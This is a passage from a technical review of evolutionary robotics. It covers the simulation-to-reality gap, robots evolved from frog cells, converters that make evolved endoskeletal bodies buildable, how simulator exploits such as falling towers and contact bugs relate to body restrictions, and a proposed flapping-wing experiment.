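The Autonomous Robot Evolution team examined this assumption in 2024. It measured the variation between robots, which it called the heterogeneous reality gap, on six of its robots with different combinations of wheels and legs. The robots had to explore an arena about two metres across, with a floor of 64 tiles, and were scored on the proportion of tiles they visited. In simulation all six scored between 0.21 and 0.28, or about 14 to 18 tiles, so the simulator gave little reason to prefer any of them.

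The team then ran each physical robot ten times with the controller from simulation. On average, the robots with legs scored higher than those with wheels, because the wheels consistently caught on the edges of the tiles. However, the scores of the robots with legs varied more.

Next, the team tried 100 variations of each controller on the physical robot, then tested the best variation ten more times. All six robots improved, and those with wheels appeared to improve the most. A project that selects robots by how well they transfer directly would therefore probably keep the ones with legs, while a project that lets them learn first would be more likely to keep the ones with wheels.

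The team chose these six robots to illustrate the problem, so they do not show how often a simulator would mislead selection. Each body also may not have needed its own correction. The tile edges are part of the floor, and adding them to the simulator once would have made it more accurate for every robot with wheels. The team replies to such proposals that greater fidelity takes more computing time and that calibration becomes much harder as the range of bodies grows. That seems right for slack joints or colliding limbs, which depend on the individual body, but it is less convincing for a missing feature of the floor.

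Physical results can also influence which bodies evolve next. According to the team, only one earlier project had done this. Its researchers built the best robots from simulation, adjusted the simulator's constraints by hand and evolved again from those robots. The second batch behaved more like its simulated versions than the first did.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution team made such feedback a regular part of evolution. In each round, ten separate populations produced 500 simulated designs, and the team chose five to build. After each physical robot had refined its controller, the team ranked the five by performance and by how varied their mutated offspring were. Mutated copies of the top robot started four of the next ten populations, and copies of the second, third and fourth started three, two and one, respectively.

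The team built 20 robots over four rounds of five. Before any refinement on hardware, the robots in the second round performed better than those in the first, but those in the third did worse than those in the second. The team suggests that simulated evolution may have moved toward bodies that transfer poorly to hardware. With only five robots per round, the drop could also be chance. But it is what we would expect if the objection is right, because the physical tests covered only the five parents, and hundreds of simulated designs separated them from the next robots built.

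### Evolution on a physical robot

Testing every candidate in hardware removes simulator exploits, but building the bodies is slow. The Autonomous Robot Evolution team's printed skeletons took about four hours each, and the team estimated that one fabricator with one printer would need 23 months to make 1,000 robots. Assembly went wrong in nine of the first 20 attempts. Some researchers, including Brodbeck and colleagues, have still evolved bodies by testing every candidate in hardware.

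Nygaard and colleagues found a way to test many bodies while building only one robot. Their 5.5 kg, four-legged robot has motors that change the length of its legs. The upper segment of each leg can extend by 25 mm and the lower by 95 mm, so a leg measures between 550 and 670 mm. Evolution set these two lengths and eight gait parameters, such as step length and frequency.

For each candidate, the robot adjusted its legs, walked up to one and a half metres forwards and walked back. Cameras measured its speed, and a sensor on the body measured how much it shook and tilted. Speed and stability were separate objectives, so each run produced a range of compromises between them. Each run had eight generations of eight candidates, so an experiment of three runs had 192 evaluations. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploring Mechanically Self-Reconfiguring Robots for Autonomous Design*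 that a run took about 90 minutes, including pauses to let the motors cool and deal with falls.

Nygaard and colleagues ran the experiment once at 14.8 volts and once at 12 volts. The lower voltage reduced the torque and speed of the joints by about 20 per cent. The fastest candidates reached about 9 metres per minute at the higher voltage and just over 6 at the lower one. At low and moderate speeds the two groups performed about equally well, but their bodies differed. On average, the final candidates used 50 per cent of the available leg extension at the higher voltage and 35 per cent at the lower one. The researchers compare shorter legs to a lower gear, which gives up speed for torque. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the experiment with fixed legs, so it is unclear how much the change in length helped.

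The measurements were repeatable. The team tested five of the candidates from the higher-voltage runs ten more times on a different day, and each one's mean speed was within about 3 per cent of the speed recorded during evolution. None of the designs that other teams transferred from simulation have come as close as consistently.

However, the faster of these candidates performed much worse when the team lowered the voltage without evolving them again. The fastest slowed from 8.96 to 5.59 metres per minute, a loss of 38 per cent, while the two slowest lost less than 7 per cent and became slightly steadier. A battery that runs down can cause a similar drop in voltage. In earlier tests with gaits designed by hand, long legs worked best in a covered garage and short ones on ice. A robot that evolves in one laboratory can therefore become too finely adjusted to it, much as others do to a simulator.

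Hardware that can change its own shape also restricts the body severely. Nygaard and colleagues' search could change only two lengths, which were the same for all four legs. It could not add a leg, move a joint or change the width of the body. People had also designed the basic crawling gait and capped its theoretical speed at 10 metres per minute so that the robot would not damage itself. Nygaard and colleagues acknowledge the limited range of bodies and hope that modular or soft robots will offer more. So far, doing without a simulator in this way has required a narrower choice of bodies than Golem's bars or EMERGE's modules allowed.

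## Evolving freely and making the design buildable afterwards

Nygaard and colleagues could test many bodies on one robot only because the bodies differed so little. Guo and colleagues argue for the opposite approach, which is to let evolution use any body the simulator can represent and leave motors, batteries and manufacturing until after the search. Bodies made of plain voxels or springs are quick to simulate and easy to mutate, since they have no wiring for a mutation to break. Restricting evolution to particular parts, such as Golem's bars or Yu and colleagues' modules, brings designs closer to reality but limits how varied and complex the robots can become.

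Researchers can apply manufacturing rules to finished designs with a filter, which discards unbuildable designs, or a converter, which alters them to make them buildable. A project that made robots from frog cells used a filter, and Guo and colleagues wrote a converter.

### Robots made from frog cells

Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, evolved voxel bodies in simulation and made one of them from living tissue. Each position in an 8 × 8 × 7 lattice could be empty, passive or contractile, which allows 3⁴⁴⁸ patterns (about 5.6 × 10²¹³). Passive voxels represented skin cells and contractile voxels represented heart muscle, both of which the team could take from frog embryos. Fitness was the distance travelled in ten seconds. The team ran evolution 100 times from different random populations and kept the winner of each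 run.

The first 100 winning designs did not transfer from simulation to real organisms. The simulated world was dry land with normal gravity, and evolution could set the timing of every voxel's contraction. The winners consisted entirely of muscle and moved by bounding, spending on average 47 per cent of each gait cycle off the ground. The real organisms lived in a dish of water and always kept part of their underside touching the bottom of the dish.

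After tests on real organisms, Kriegman and colleagues corrected the simulation and ran evolution again. They added drag, reduced gravity to about a hundredth of its normal strength and slowed the contractions from five per second to two, because the real tissue contracts about once per second. They also gave each voxel a random timing that evolution could not adjust, but left the shape and tissues free to evolve. The new winning designs touched the floor for 93.3 per cent of the trial, up from 52.7 per cent.

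The team then ranked the 100 new winners by robustness. It made 20 copies of each, scrambled the timing of the contractions in every copy, and measured how fast the copies moved. Starting with the most robust design, a build filter checked three things:

1. The top and bottom layers each consist of a single tissue, so that a person can build the body by stacking layers.
2. Every gap is at least two voxels wide, because developing cells close gaps narrower than about 100 micrometres.
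3. More than half of the body is passive.

Kriegman (2020) reports in *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine* that the 14 most robust designs all failed the buildability rules. Twelve had too much muscle, ten had gaps that were too narrow and four broke the layering rule, and most failed more than one rule. The fifteenth design passed, and the team built it. Kriegman does not report how many of the 100 designs would have passed. Three of the 14 failed only the muscle rule, which was meant to save energy and leave room for other kinds of cell, so the team could probably have built those three too.

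A filter needs many designs to choose from. If one winner in 15 passes, ten runs have only an even chance of producing a buildable design, while 100 runs almost certainly produce one. Each run took at least 18 hours on a 24-thread computer. A filter can also reject every design that works. When the team evolved bodies to throw an object, three of five runs produced limbs that could throw, but all three designs were solid muscle and failed the filter.

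To build the chosen design, the team placed heart tissue between two layers of skin tissue, let them heal together and carved the result with forceps and a fine cautery electrode. The finished organisms were less than a millimetre across and only roughly matched the design. Across four photographs, the largest mismatch in tissue position averaged 323 micrometres, or 38 per cent of the organism's largest diameter. This measure is harsh because it counts only the worst-placed tissue, but the photographed organisms were made by a slower method that places cells more accurately than the one used for the movement tests.

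Kriegman and colleagues made six organisms from the design and recorded whether each went forwards, backwards, left or right. All six moved in the predicted direction, but one hardly moved, so the team counted five successes. Random headings would produce five or more successes in about one of every 215 such experiments. When the team turned the design upside down, it travelled much less far both in simulation and in the dish. This is good evidence that the evolved shape caused the movement. The two best silicone robots, by contrast, moved in the wrong direction. However, the evidence comes from six copies of one design, and the team did not test whether the organisms moved as fast as the simulation predicted.

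### Skeletons inside soft bodies

A converter may be able to fix designs that a filter would discard. Guo and colleagues wrote theirs for a more elaborate kind of body. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (Li, Kong and Kriegman, 2024) had introduced these robots, which have rigid bones connected by hinges and surrounded by soft tissue. A body occupies a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells, and each cell is empty, soft or part of a particular bone. A bone can have any shape that fits the grid, even one with a hole through it.

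Changing single cells at random would rarely produce a working skeleton. Li and colleagues therefore generated examples of valid bodies from star-shaped pieces and trained a neural network to compress each body into 512 numbers, much as Yu and colleagues compressed their trees of modules into eight numbers. The 512 numbers are the genotype. After decoding a genotype, the program adds hinges between bones and covers any exposed bone with a thin layer of soft tissue.

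In each generation, the program drew 64 designs from a normal distribution over the 512 numbers, and a single controller learned to drive all of them by reinforcement learning. The program then shifted the distribution towards the designs that had travelled best. To test whether the bodies had improved as well as the controller, Li and colleagues trained a new controller from scratch for the first population and another for a later one. The later bodies performed much better.

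On flat ground, evolution produced snake-like robots with only two joints, and no legs appeared within 100 generations. Legs evolved when the researchers penalised bodies for staying within five centimetres of the ground. On ground with potholes, evolution produced longer bodies, often with broad feet that pushed against the walls of the holes. Even with an almost unlimited choice of bodies, evolution produced complicated robots only when the task required them. This weakens the claim that rules about parts are what hold evolution back, at least for simple tasks.

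The search gave a large negative score to designs with fewer than two joints or less than 20 per cent bone. But the simulation contained no motors, batteries or wires, and bones could pass through one another because the simulator did not model collisions between rigid parts. Li and colleagues built none of the designs and considered this the most important limitation of their work.

### Fitting the motors, electronics and wires

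Guo and colleagues divide the conversion into four stages, which they call virtual, semi-virtual, semi-real and real. The virtual stage is the evolved design, with its voxels and hinges. In the semi-virtual stage, the converter turns the bones and soft tissue into surfaces made of small triangles, which design software and 3D printers can read. At each joint, it cuts a cylinder out of the bones to make room for a motor and clears away the surrounding soft tissue.

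In the semi-real stage, three programs called solvers add the hardware:

1. The motor solver estimates how far each joint can turn and carves away bone that would get in the way. It then slides a ready-made motor holder and connector along the joint's axis to find the best place to attach them.
2. The electronics solver hollows out space for the battery and the controller box at a bone's centre of mass, trying different orientations. If no single bone can hold both, it divides them between the largest bones.
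3. The wire solver finds short paths along the surface between the motors and the controller, smooths them and cuts tunnels for the wires.

If a solver finds no solution, the conversion stops and the program reports the reason. The motor solver compares positions by the formula

score = √(V₁V₂) + α(V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is the volume of the holder that lies inside one bone, V₂ the volume of the connector that lies inside the other, and α a weight. If either volume is below a minimum, the score is zero. The square root favours a good grip on both bones. Volumes of 5 and 5 score 5 + 10α, for example, while volumes of 9 and 1 score only 3 + 10α. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, overlap gives only an estimate of strength, and the solver does not calculate whether the mount would break under load.

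In the real stage, a printer makes the bones from hard plastic and the skin from flexible plastic. A person then installs the hardware without having to redraw any part.

### Two thirds of random designs

Guo and colleagues tested the converter on 1,000 random genotypes. The last column below converts their percentages into approximate numbers of designs.

| Solver | Share of designs that passed | Failures per 1,000 designs |
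|---|---|---|
| Motors | 89.24% | 108 |
| Electronics | 77.85% | 198 |
| Wires | 99.87% | 1 |
| Complete conversion | 66.96% | 330 |

Most failures occurred because the bones had too little room for the battery and controller. In the motor failures, neighbouring bones were typically too far apart to hold both halves of the mount. The three rates multiply to about 69.4 per cent, slightly more than the reported total, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also describe designs whose bones and joints did not form a valid tree for simulation. Their table has no row for these designs, so such failures may account for the difference.

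The converter may have caused some of the electronics failures. The solver checks for space only at a bone's centre of mass, which can lie outside a curved bone, as the centre of a ring does. A better solver would probably convert more designs.

In other respects, the 66.96 per cent pass rate may overstate buildability. The converter scores how easily a person could insert the electronics and whether the finished parts overlap, but a design can pass with a poor score on both. The test designs were also random, whereas a project would want to build evolved winners. Selection could favour bodies that are unusually hard to build, such as fast robots with thin bones. The 14 most robust winners among the frog-cell designs all failed the build filter. A pass rate for evolved skeletons would be a better measure of the method.

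### One evolved robot with three legs

Guo and colleagues built one evolved design, a three-legged robot, from the converter's blueprint. It rocks back and forth on its single hind leg while its left and right forelegs touch the ground in turn. A small neural network trained in simulation controlled the robot. The network received the robot's orientation and rotation, the positions and speeds of its motors, and the network's own previous command, and set the target position of each joint. It worked on the physical robot without further training.

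According to Guo and colleagues, the robot's gait and forward speed "qualitatively matched" those of the simulated design. They give no speeds, number of trials or measure of error. A qualitative comparison is informative about gait, because the robot evidently used its legs as intended, but it is much less informative about speed. Golem's arrow, for example, moved by the same mechanism as its simulated version but covered only 38 per cent of the distance.

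The team also built a robot from a body that a person had drawn in voxels and that the 512-number encoding apparently could not represent. This shows that the converter can handle bodies from other sources, but it is not a second case of evolved movement surviving conversion. One robot is thin evidence for a method intended to work on almost any body.

### A score for a body that no longer exists

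Conversion changes the body after evolution has scored it. The converter removes bone and soft tissue around the joints, hollows out the largest bones and adds motors, a battery and a controller, all of which have weight. Golem's conversion program changed much less. For a converted robot,

real distance = simulated distance − loss from conversion − reality gap

Selection does not account for the second term or the third. Suppose that design A travels 100 cm in simulation and loses 40 cm through conversion, while design B travels 80 cm and loses 10 cm. Evolution would select A, but even with a perfect simulator, B would travel farther after conversion (70 cm against 60 cm). Simulating the converted bodies and selecting among them again would reveal such cases. Guo and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and their results, from one robot with no measured distances, do not show how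 large either loss was.

A successful conversion is also almost no evidence that the simulated motion was realistic. The solvers handle space and attachment, but none calculates the forces between a foot and the floor. If a design scores well because the simulated friction is wrong, the converter will still fit it with motors. Filters can have a similar weakness. The one used for the bounding frog-cell designs checked only the arrangement of tissues, and the team discovered from watching real organisms that the gaits were unrealistic.

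The converter partly corrects for one simulator error, which is that bones can pass through each other. A gait that depends on this is a physics exploit. Where the two bones share a joint, the motor solver removes the material that would collide, which may make the movement possible with thinner bones. It does not do this for bones without a common joint, so two legs that swing through each other in simulation would still collide in reality.

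### Moving the rules back into the search

In response to the objection that a third of designs fail, Guo and colleagues mapped the failed designs by their 512 numbers. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in which given groups differ most. The motor failures, the electronics failures and the designs without a valid tree formed three distinct clusters. They suggest that evolution could avoid these regions, or that a penalty during the training of the encoding could make such designs less common.

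The map is weaker evidence than it looks. If it was fitted to the roughly 330 failures among the 1,000 designs, each design was described by more numbers than there were designs to separate. The method can then usually separate any three groups, even groups chosen at random. The map also separated the kinds of failure from one another, whereas evolution would need to distinguish failures from successes. A fairer test would be to predict which new designs will fail. I expect this would work fairly well because the causes of failure are simple. For example, an encoding that can control the thickness of bones can probably avoid bones too thin for a battery.

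But making evolution avoid those regions puts the buildability constraint back into the search. This would be easy, since Li and colleagues already gave a large negative score to designs with too little bone. Changing the encoding would go further and bring the evolvable space closer to the viable space, which is what Lipson and Pollack wanted from printable parts. In the frog-cell project, Kriegman and colleagues similarly fed differences between simulated and real organisms back into evolution as constraints, and proposed a filter to steer the search away from designs nobody can build.

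The case for the converter is therefore stronger than the case for leaving manufacturing until the end. When its rules apply, the converter makes many bodies buildable that a kit of bars or modules could not form. It depends on a fixed motor, battery and controller, which Guo and colleagues call its most important limitation. A smaller controller box would presumably let some of the failed designs pass. Running the converter during evolution would let the simulator score the body that people will build, provided that each conversion is fast enough to repeat for thousands of designs.

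## Which exploits a restricted body can and cannot stop

Unlike Guo and colleagues' converter, a parts rule applied during evolution limits which bodies the simulator scores. It can therefore stop an exploit that needs a particular kind of body, but it does little to stop one that needs only contact between a foot and the floor.

Lehman and colleagues file most of their exploits under two headings, misspecified fitness functions and bugs that evolution uncovered. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that covers machine learning more widely, similarly separate solutions that satisfy only the letter of a task from solutions that break the intended limits of the environment. To choose a remedy, it helps to divide the cases further, by what each exploit depends on:

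| What the exploit depends on | Example | Does a parts rule stop it? | Does a better simulator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An impossible body | Two parts in the same place, or a motor of unlimited strength | Yes, if the rule covers that feature | Overlaps yes, excess strength no |
| A numerical error | Energy gained by twitching | Partly, if parts have a minimum size and a top speed | Yes |
| False contact or friction | A body that bounces off a floor it has sunk into | Rarely, and mostly by luck | Yes, if someone can find the fault |
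| A loophole in the score | A tall body that falls over | Sometimes, through a limit on size | No |

### Bodies that could not exist

Two of Lehman and colleagues' cases from outside robotics show why the answer in the first row is divided. In one, Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the best earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The design met the formal specification. A limit on thickness would have ruled it out, but tracing the light more accurately would not.

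In the other case, William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. Here the energy model was wrong because it did not prevent this. The physicists patched the model, but evolution then found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. A rule that kept atoms a minimum distance apart would have had the same effect as the first patch.

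As with the carbon atoms, either remedy works for overlapping robot parts. Sims used both. His program ran a short simulation that pushed overlapping parts apart, then discarded any creature whose parts still overlapped.

The laws of mechanics set no upper limit on a motor's force, so even a perfect simulator given a motor of unlimited strength would correctly compute a leap that no real robot could make. The limit has to come from measurements of a real motor. Rules about which parts a body can use work best against impossible bodies, but only if they cover the parts' strength as well as their shape.

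### Errors that depend on speed and size

Even a realistic limit on strength can leave numerical errors in place. In the published version of his system, Sims made the greatest force at a joint proportional to the cross-sectional area of the parts it connected. If L is the length of a limb and its proportions stay the same, then

greatest force ∝ L²

mass ∝ L³

acceleration ∝ L² ÷ L³ = 1/L

time for one swing ∝ L

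A limb one tenth as long can therefore swing ten times as often. The energy the Euler method adds at each step grows with the square of the frequency, so it would be 100 times as large for the small limb. A creature that obeyed this strength rule could still have swum by twitching small limbs.

Real motors also have a minimum size and a top speed, and these limits would prevent the worst of the false energy gains in simulation. Moreno and Faiña limited their motors to 25 revolutions per minute. With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a simulated mass swinging at this rate on an undamped spring gains only about 0.07 per cent of its energy per step, but over a 38-second trial its energy grows to about 13 times its initial value. Damping would absorb some of this, but a more accurate integration method is a more reliable fix.

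Control software can also trigger numerical errors. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft on the deck of a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the brakes press on the drums. Evolution almost immediately produced programs with nearly perfect scores. They braked so hard that the force became too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. Capping brake pressure at the limit of real brakes would have kept the force within range. A rule about shapes would not have applied, because evolution was changing only the control software.

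### Standard cubes on a false floor

Contact errors can arise even with ordinary bodies. When Sims evolved creatures to jump, some struck the corners of two of their own parts together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. In the video game NERO, robots with evolving neural networks learned to walk up vertical walls by wiggling, which exploited a little-known bug in the game's physics engine. Taylor and Massey, who repeated Sims's work with an off-the-shelf commercial engine, also pointed out deficiencies in engines of that kind.

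A parts rule might happen to prevent one of these exploits. For example, Golem's round bars have no box corners to strike together. But a designer who chose the rule for that reason would already know about the bug and could repair it instead.

In another of Lehman and colleagues' cases, evolution exploited contact errors using a body made entirely of standard cubes. They attribute the case to Cheney and colleagues and cite the 2013 work on soft robots. Those robots were built from voxels on a lattice that was, by default, ten voxels wide in each direction.

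To save computing time, the simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be. It treated bodies with many voxels as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution then produced bodies with only a few voxels, which got long time steps. Their lowest voxels could sink into the ground between time steps, before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected the overlap with an upward force, and the resulting vibration carried the robot quickly across the floor.

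The length of the step matters because

depth before detection ≤ downward speed × time step

energy stored in the contact = ½ × contact stiffness × depth²

A time step ten times as long lets a voxel sink ten times as deep, which stores 100 times as much energy. The damping and the integration method determine how much of this energy the robot keeps.

This account does not quite match the published simulator. In *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects*, Hiller and Lipson (2014) give the same rule for the time step as in their 2012 description, and it does not depend on the number of voxels. Cheney and colleagues may have used a different version. Hiller and Lipson kept the Euler method even though more accurate ones existed. The alternative they considered, a Runge-Kutta method, looks ahead within each step, which they thought unsuitable for large numbers of voxels that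 stick and slip on a floor. So the better integration that Sims adopted for rigid blocks is not always easy to apply to soft bodies.

To deal with the vibrating robots, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, changed how the time step was calculated and raised the minimum size of a body. Only the minimum size restricted the body, as the other two changes altered the simulator. It was not a buildability constraint, because a robot of a few cubes is easier to build than one of several hundred. A rule favouring robots that are easy to build would have favoured small bodies and made the exploit more common.

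One of Cheney and colleagues' published experiments shows how this could happen. To represent the effort of carrying weight, it used

score = distance × (1 − number of voxels ÷ 1,000)

A robot of 400 voxels kept 60 per cent of its distance, while a robot of five would have kept 99.5 per cent. If the faulty time step had still been in use, this penalty would have pushed evolution towards the bodies that benefited from the fault.

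### Why printable bars do not correct friction

For a robot that pushes itself along the floor,

distance = number of strokes × length of a stroke × (1 − share lost to slipping)

A rule about bars and motors affects the length of a limb's stroke. The share of that stroke lost to slipping depends on the forces and materials where the limb touches the floor, and the simulator calculates it by the same method for every body. If the simulator predicts a loss of 10 per cent and the true loss is 70 per cent, the robot will cover a third of the predicted distance, whether or not a printer could make its limbs. This probably happened to Golem's slipping limbs.

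A small set of parts makes friction easier to measure because there are only a few materials to test. But accurate measurements help only if the friction model has the right form. Kriegman and colleagues found no pair of friction coefficients that made all nine of their voxel robots move in the right direction.

### Creatures that score by falling over

A body can score by falling over without relying on any error. Lehman and colleagues report that Sims measured the average ground speed of his land creatures over ten simulated seconds, and that the creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault to keep moving after the fall.

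If a uniform tower of height H tips over without its base slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by H/2. Over a trial of length T,

average speed from falling = H ÷ 2T

Over ten seconds, a two-metre tower averages 0.1 metres per second and a 20-metre tower averages 1 metre per second. Growing taller therefore raises the score without any change in the controller, even in a perfect simulator.

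A height limit works because it restricts how much a creature can gain by falling. If no creature can be taller than half a metre, a creature can score at most 2.5 centimetres per second by falling, and any creature that walks faster will win. A somersault would raise this maximum somewhat, but the maximum would still depend on height.

Whether a buildability constraint limits height depends partly on how the robot is made. A printer has a maximum build height, but modules can be stacked. A tower of nine EMERGE modules would be about 72 centimetres tall, and falling over would move its centre of mass about 36 centimetres, far less than the 2.27 metres that the typical winner covered in simulation. Moreno and Faiña also ignored the first six seconds of each trial, so a tower that fell immediately would have gained nothing.

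Sims fixed the problem in a similar way, by giving each creature time to settle before he measured its speed. In later contests, where two creatures competed for a cube, he removed the advantage of height without forbidding tall bodies, by making taller creatures start further back. Each creature started beneath a plane that sloped upwards away from the cube. If the plane rises at 45 degrees, a creature has to start at least its own height behind the line where the plane meets the ground, so it can reach only about as far as that line by falling forwards.

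A height limit is less effective against a loophole that short bodies can also use. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Evolution produced a long pole with heavy blocks at the top. The creature kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air, and it scored almost ten times as high as the earlier jumpers.

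A body that turns upside down can lift its foot by roughly its own height. Even with bodies limited to 15 centimetres, one that turned over could therefore have scored about twice as much as one that jumped. Measuring whichever block was lowest at each moment would have made turning over much less rewarding.

### Sixteen flapping wings

The individual cases show what a restriction could stop, but not whether simpler bodies transfer better overall. Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) tested this directly on flapping wings in *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*. They built 16 wings, 13 evolved and three designed by people.

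Every wing in the design space was meant to be buildable. Each had a carbon-fibre rod along its length, ribs connected to the rod by short springs, and a surface of thin plastic film. A wing weighed about a gram, cost a dollar in materials and took about two hours to assemble. The simulator represented each wing as one or more flat blades in a row, with elastic joints between them. It used a fast, approximate model of the air and left out wake capture, the force on a wing when it meets air disturbed by its previous stroke.

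Evolution looked for wings with high lift that needed little power and torque. All the wings flapped five times a second in the same pattern, so the controller could not account for differences between them. For each wing, Rosser and colleagues calculated

complexity = ½ × (blades ÷ most blades in any design + span ÷ longest span in any design)

transfer score = (real lift − simulated lift) ÷ highest simulated lift

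A transfer score of zero means that simulation and reality agreed, and a negative score means that the real wing produced less lift than predicted. Rosser and colleagues expected agreement to worsen steadily as complexity grew, because each extra blade adds its own error. Grouping their results for the 13 evolved wings gives a different picture:

| Evolved wings | Complexity | Span | Average simulated lift | Average real lift |
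|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less complex | 0.46–0.62 | 308–393 mm | 5.0 g | 6.9 g |
| Six more complex | 0.71–0.92 | 443–526 mm | 11.3 g | 3.1 g |

The less complex wings did better in reality than in simulation, while the more complex ones lost nearly three quarters of their predicted lift. Rosser and colleagues describe the gap between simulation and reality as small, within 0.2 in either direction, up to a complexity of about 0.6. Two wings in that range fell outside this band, at +0.28 and +0.52. The simulator underestimated both, which Rosser and colleagues attribute to wake capture.

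Among the more complex wings, the gap did not keep growing with complexity. The wing with a complexity of 0.71 had the worst transfer score of all (−0.72), slightly worse than the most complex wing (−0.68). The simplest design, a single blade 50 millimetres long, scored exactly zero because it produced no lift in either simulation or reality.

Among the 13 evolved wings, those with higher simulated lift tended to produce less real lift (the rank correlation is about −0.65), so choosing a wing by its simulated lift would have been worse than choosing at random. The best real wing lifted 10.1 grams, compared with 6.4 for the best human design, but had the lowest simulated lift of the 13. The wing with the highest simulated lift, 13.9 grams, produced only 4.4 when built. Some of the wings that ranked low in simulation may have survived selection because they needed little power, but this does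 not explain why they lifted more than the others when built.

These results partly support restricting the body, since a rule that excluded the longer wings would have excluded all the large losses. But the number of parts does not seem to explain those losses. The wings with the best and worst transfer scores both had three blades, with spans of 308 and 479 millimetres respectively. A limit on span could have separated them, which a limit on parts could not, but the physical tests were needed to know where to set it.

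Predicted lift also rose with complexity in these designs. The more complex wings may have had large losses partly because selection for high lift favoured overestimates. Rosser and colleagues used only one simulator, so their experiment cannot show whether a better model of the air would have made the limit on span unnecessary.

### Testing the restriction and the simulator separately

None of the experiments described so far varies the body restriction and the accuracy of the simulator independently. Kriegman and colleagues changed friction settings and contact detail for a fixed lattice, but they re-simulated the same nine designs instead of evolving new ones. The frog-cell project did evolve new bodies after correcting its simulation, but it also stopped evolving the timing of contractions.

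Simulation accuracy can be varied. *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior* (Buckingham and Bongard, 2017) describes a chain of simulators in which controllers or bodies pass from cruder simulations to more accurate ones, while data can pass back to the cruder ones.

An experiment to separate the two effects would need four groups, with free and restricted bodies each evolved in both a crude simulator and an accurate one. All four groups would have the same task and the same number of simulated trials. Equal computing time would be unfair because the accurate simulator would complete fewer trials.

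Free bodies that nobody can build are difficult to measure. Researchers could score all four groups in a third, much more detailed simulator, but it might contain the same friction error as the others. A task in which even the free bodies can be built with enough effort would be better. Flapping wings would suit this well. Free wings could have any outline and stiffness that a person can make by hand, while restricted wings would use a few standard blades and springs. The crude simulator could be the one Rosser and colleagues used, and the accurate one could add wake capture.

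With 30 runs per group and one winner from each run, the researchers would build 120 wings. At Rosser and colleagues' figures, this would take about 240 hours of assembly and $120 of materials, not counting the test equipment. For each winner they would calculate

loss = (simulated lift − real lift) ÷ simulated lift

The pattern of average losses would then show which remedy works. The percentages below are invented for illustration:

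| Free, crude | Restricted, crude | Free, accurate | Restricted, accurate | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | The restriction prevents the losses, and accuracy adds nothing |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | Accuracy prevents the losses, and the restriction adds nothing |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 20% | Either remedy is enough, so the cheaper one will do |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | Neither remedy works without the other |
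| 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | Each remedy prevents a different share of the losses |

The cases above suggest that the result would depend on the task. Either remedy should be enough if overlapping parts were the main problem, but only accuracy should help if the main problem were friction. A task that allowed several kinds of exploit would probably give a pattern like the one in the last row.

Thirty runs per group should be enough to tell these patterns apart. If losses within a group had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the experiment could detect a difference of about 15 points between the restriction's benefits in the crude and accurate simulators.

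A fifth group would make the result easier to interpret. Its bodies would follow an arbitrary rule, unrelated to manufacturing, that allowed about as many designs as the standard parts do. If this rule reduced losses in the crude simulator as much as the standard parts did, the benefit would come from having fewer designs to search, not from using real parts.

The researchers would also have to report the real lift in each group, because a restriction can produce a small loss by leaving only poor designs, like the 50-millimetre wing. They would need to watch the winning designs move too, because a design that uses a loophole in the score, as the falling towers did, performs as well in reality as in simulation and would show no loss in any group.

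## What restricted bodies give up

To judge a buildability constraint, we also need to know which bodies and ways of moving it prevents evolution from reaching. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project left an unusually frank record of these losses, which Angus and colleagues present as lessons rather than as a successful system for others to copy.

### Printed skeletons with clip-on parts

The team wanted more freedom of shape than a kit of modules allows. Each robot combines a plastic skeleton, 3D-printed to an evolved design, with several prefabricated parts that the team calls organs. The head organ holds the battery and a small computer. The other organs are wheels, sensors, powered joints and caster balls, which roll freely without a motor. A robot arm pushes the head into the skeleton, pulls the skeleton off the printer, clips on the other organs and plugs their cables into the head.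 The team chose headphone cables because their round, tapered plugs go in even when the arm is slightly off target.

The printer and the robot arm limit the skeleton's shape. The printer's plate is 280 mm wide, and the base for the head takes up a square about 130 mm wide in the middle. This leaves about 75 mm on each side, which is only about four of the 18 mm voxels that the program builds skeletons from. The printer can build up to 250 mm high, but the robot arm reaches in from above, so the space over the head and over every clip has to stay empty. Surfaces that overhang at less than 45 degrees to the horizontal need scaffolding underneath, which a person would have to remove.

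The most damaging rule is that the underside must be flat. The printer builds upwards from a flat plate, so every skeleton has one flat side, and because the head is inserted from above, that side is always the bottom. Evolution cannot attach a wheel there or shape the plastic to ride over bumps. The underside determines a ground robot's clearance and how its wheels and limbs meet the terrain. Printing the skeleton on its side or upside down would have freed the underside, but the head needs a vertical cavity that is open at the top, and changing that would have meant redesigning much of the system.

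Many of these rules come from automatic assembly more than from printing. A person could cut away scaffolding, turn the skeleton over and attach a wheel underneath, but the project's viable phenotype space contained only bodies that its own robot arm could assemble.

### At most two joints in a limb

The power supply limited the length of the limbs, because the voltage lost in a chain of cables can reset a joint's microcontroller. In this system, each cable has a resistance of about one ohm, and the limb can lose about 2 volts before a reset becomes likely. If the first of two joints draws I₁ amperes and the second I₂, then

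voltage lost = (I₁ + I₂) + I₂ = I₁ + 2I₂

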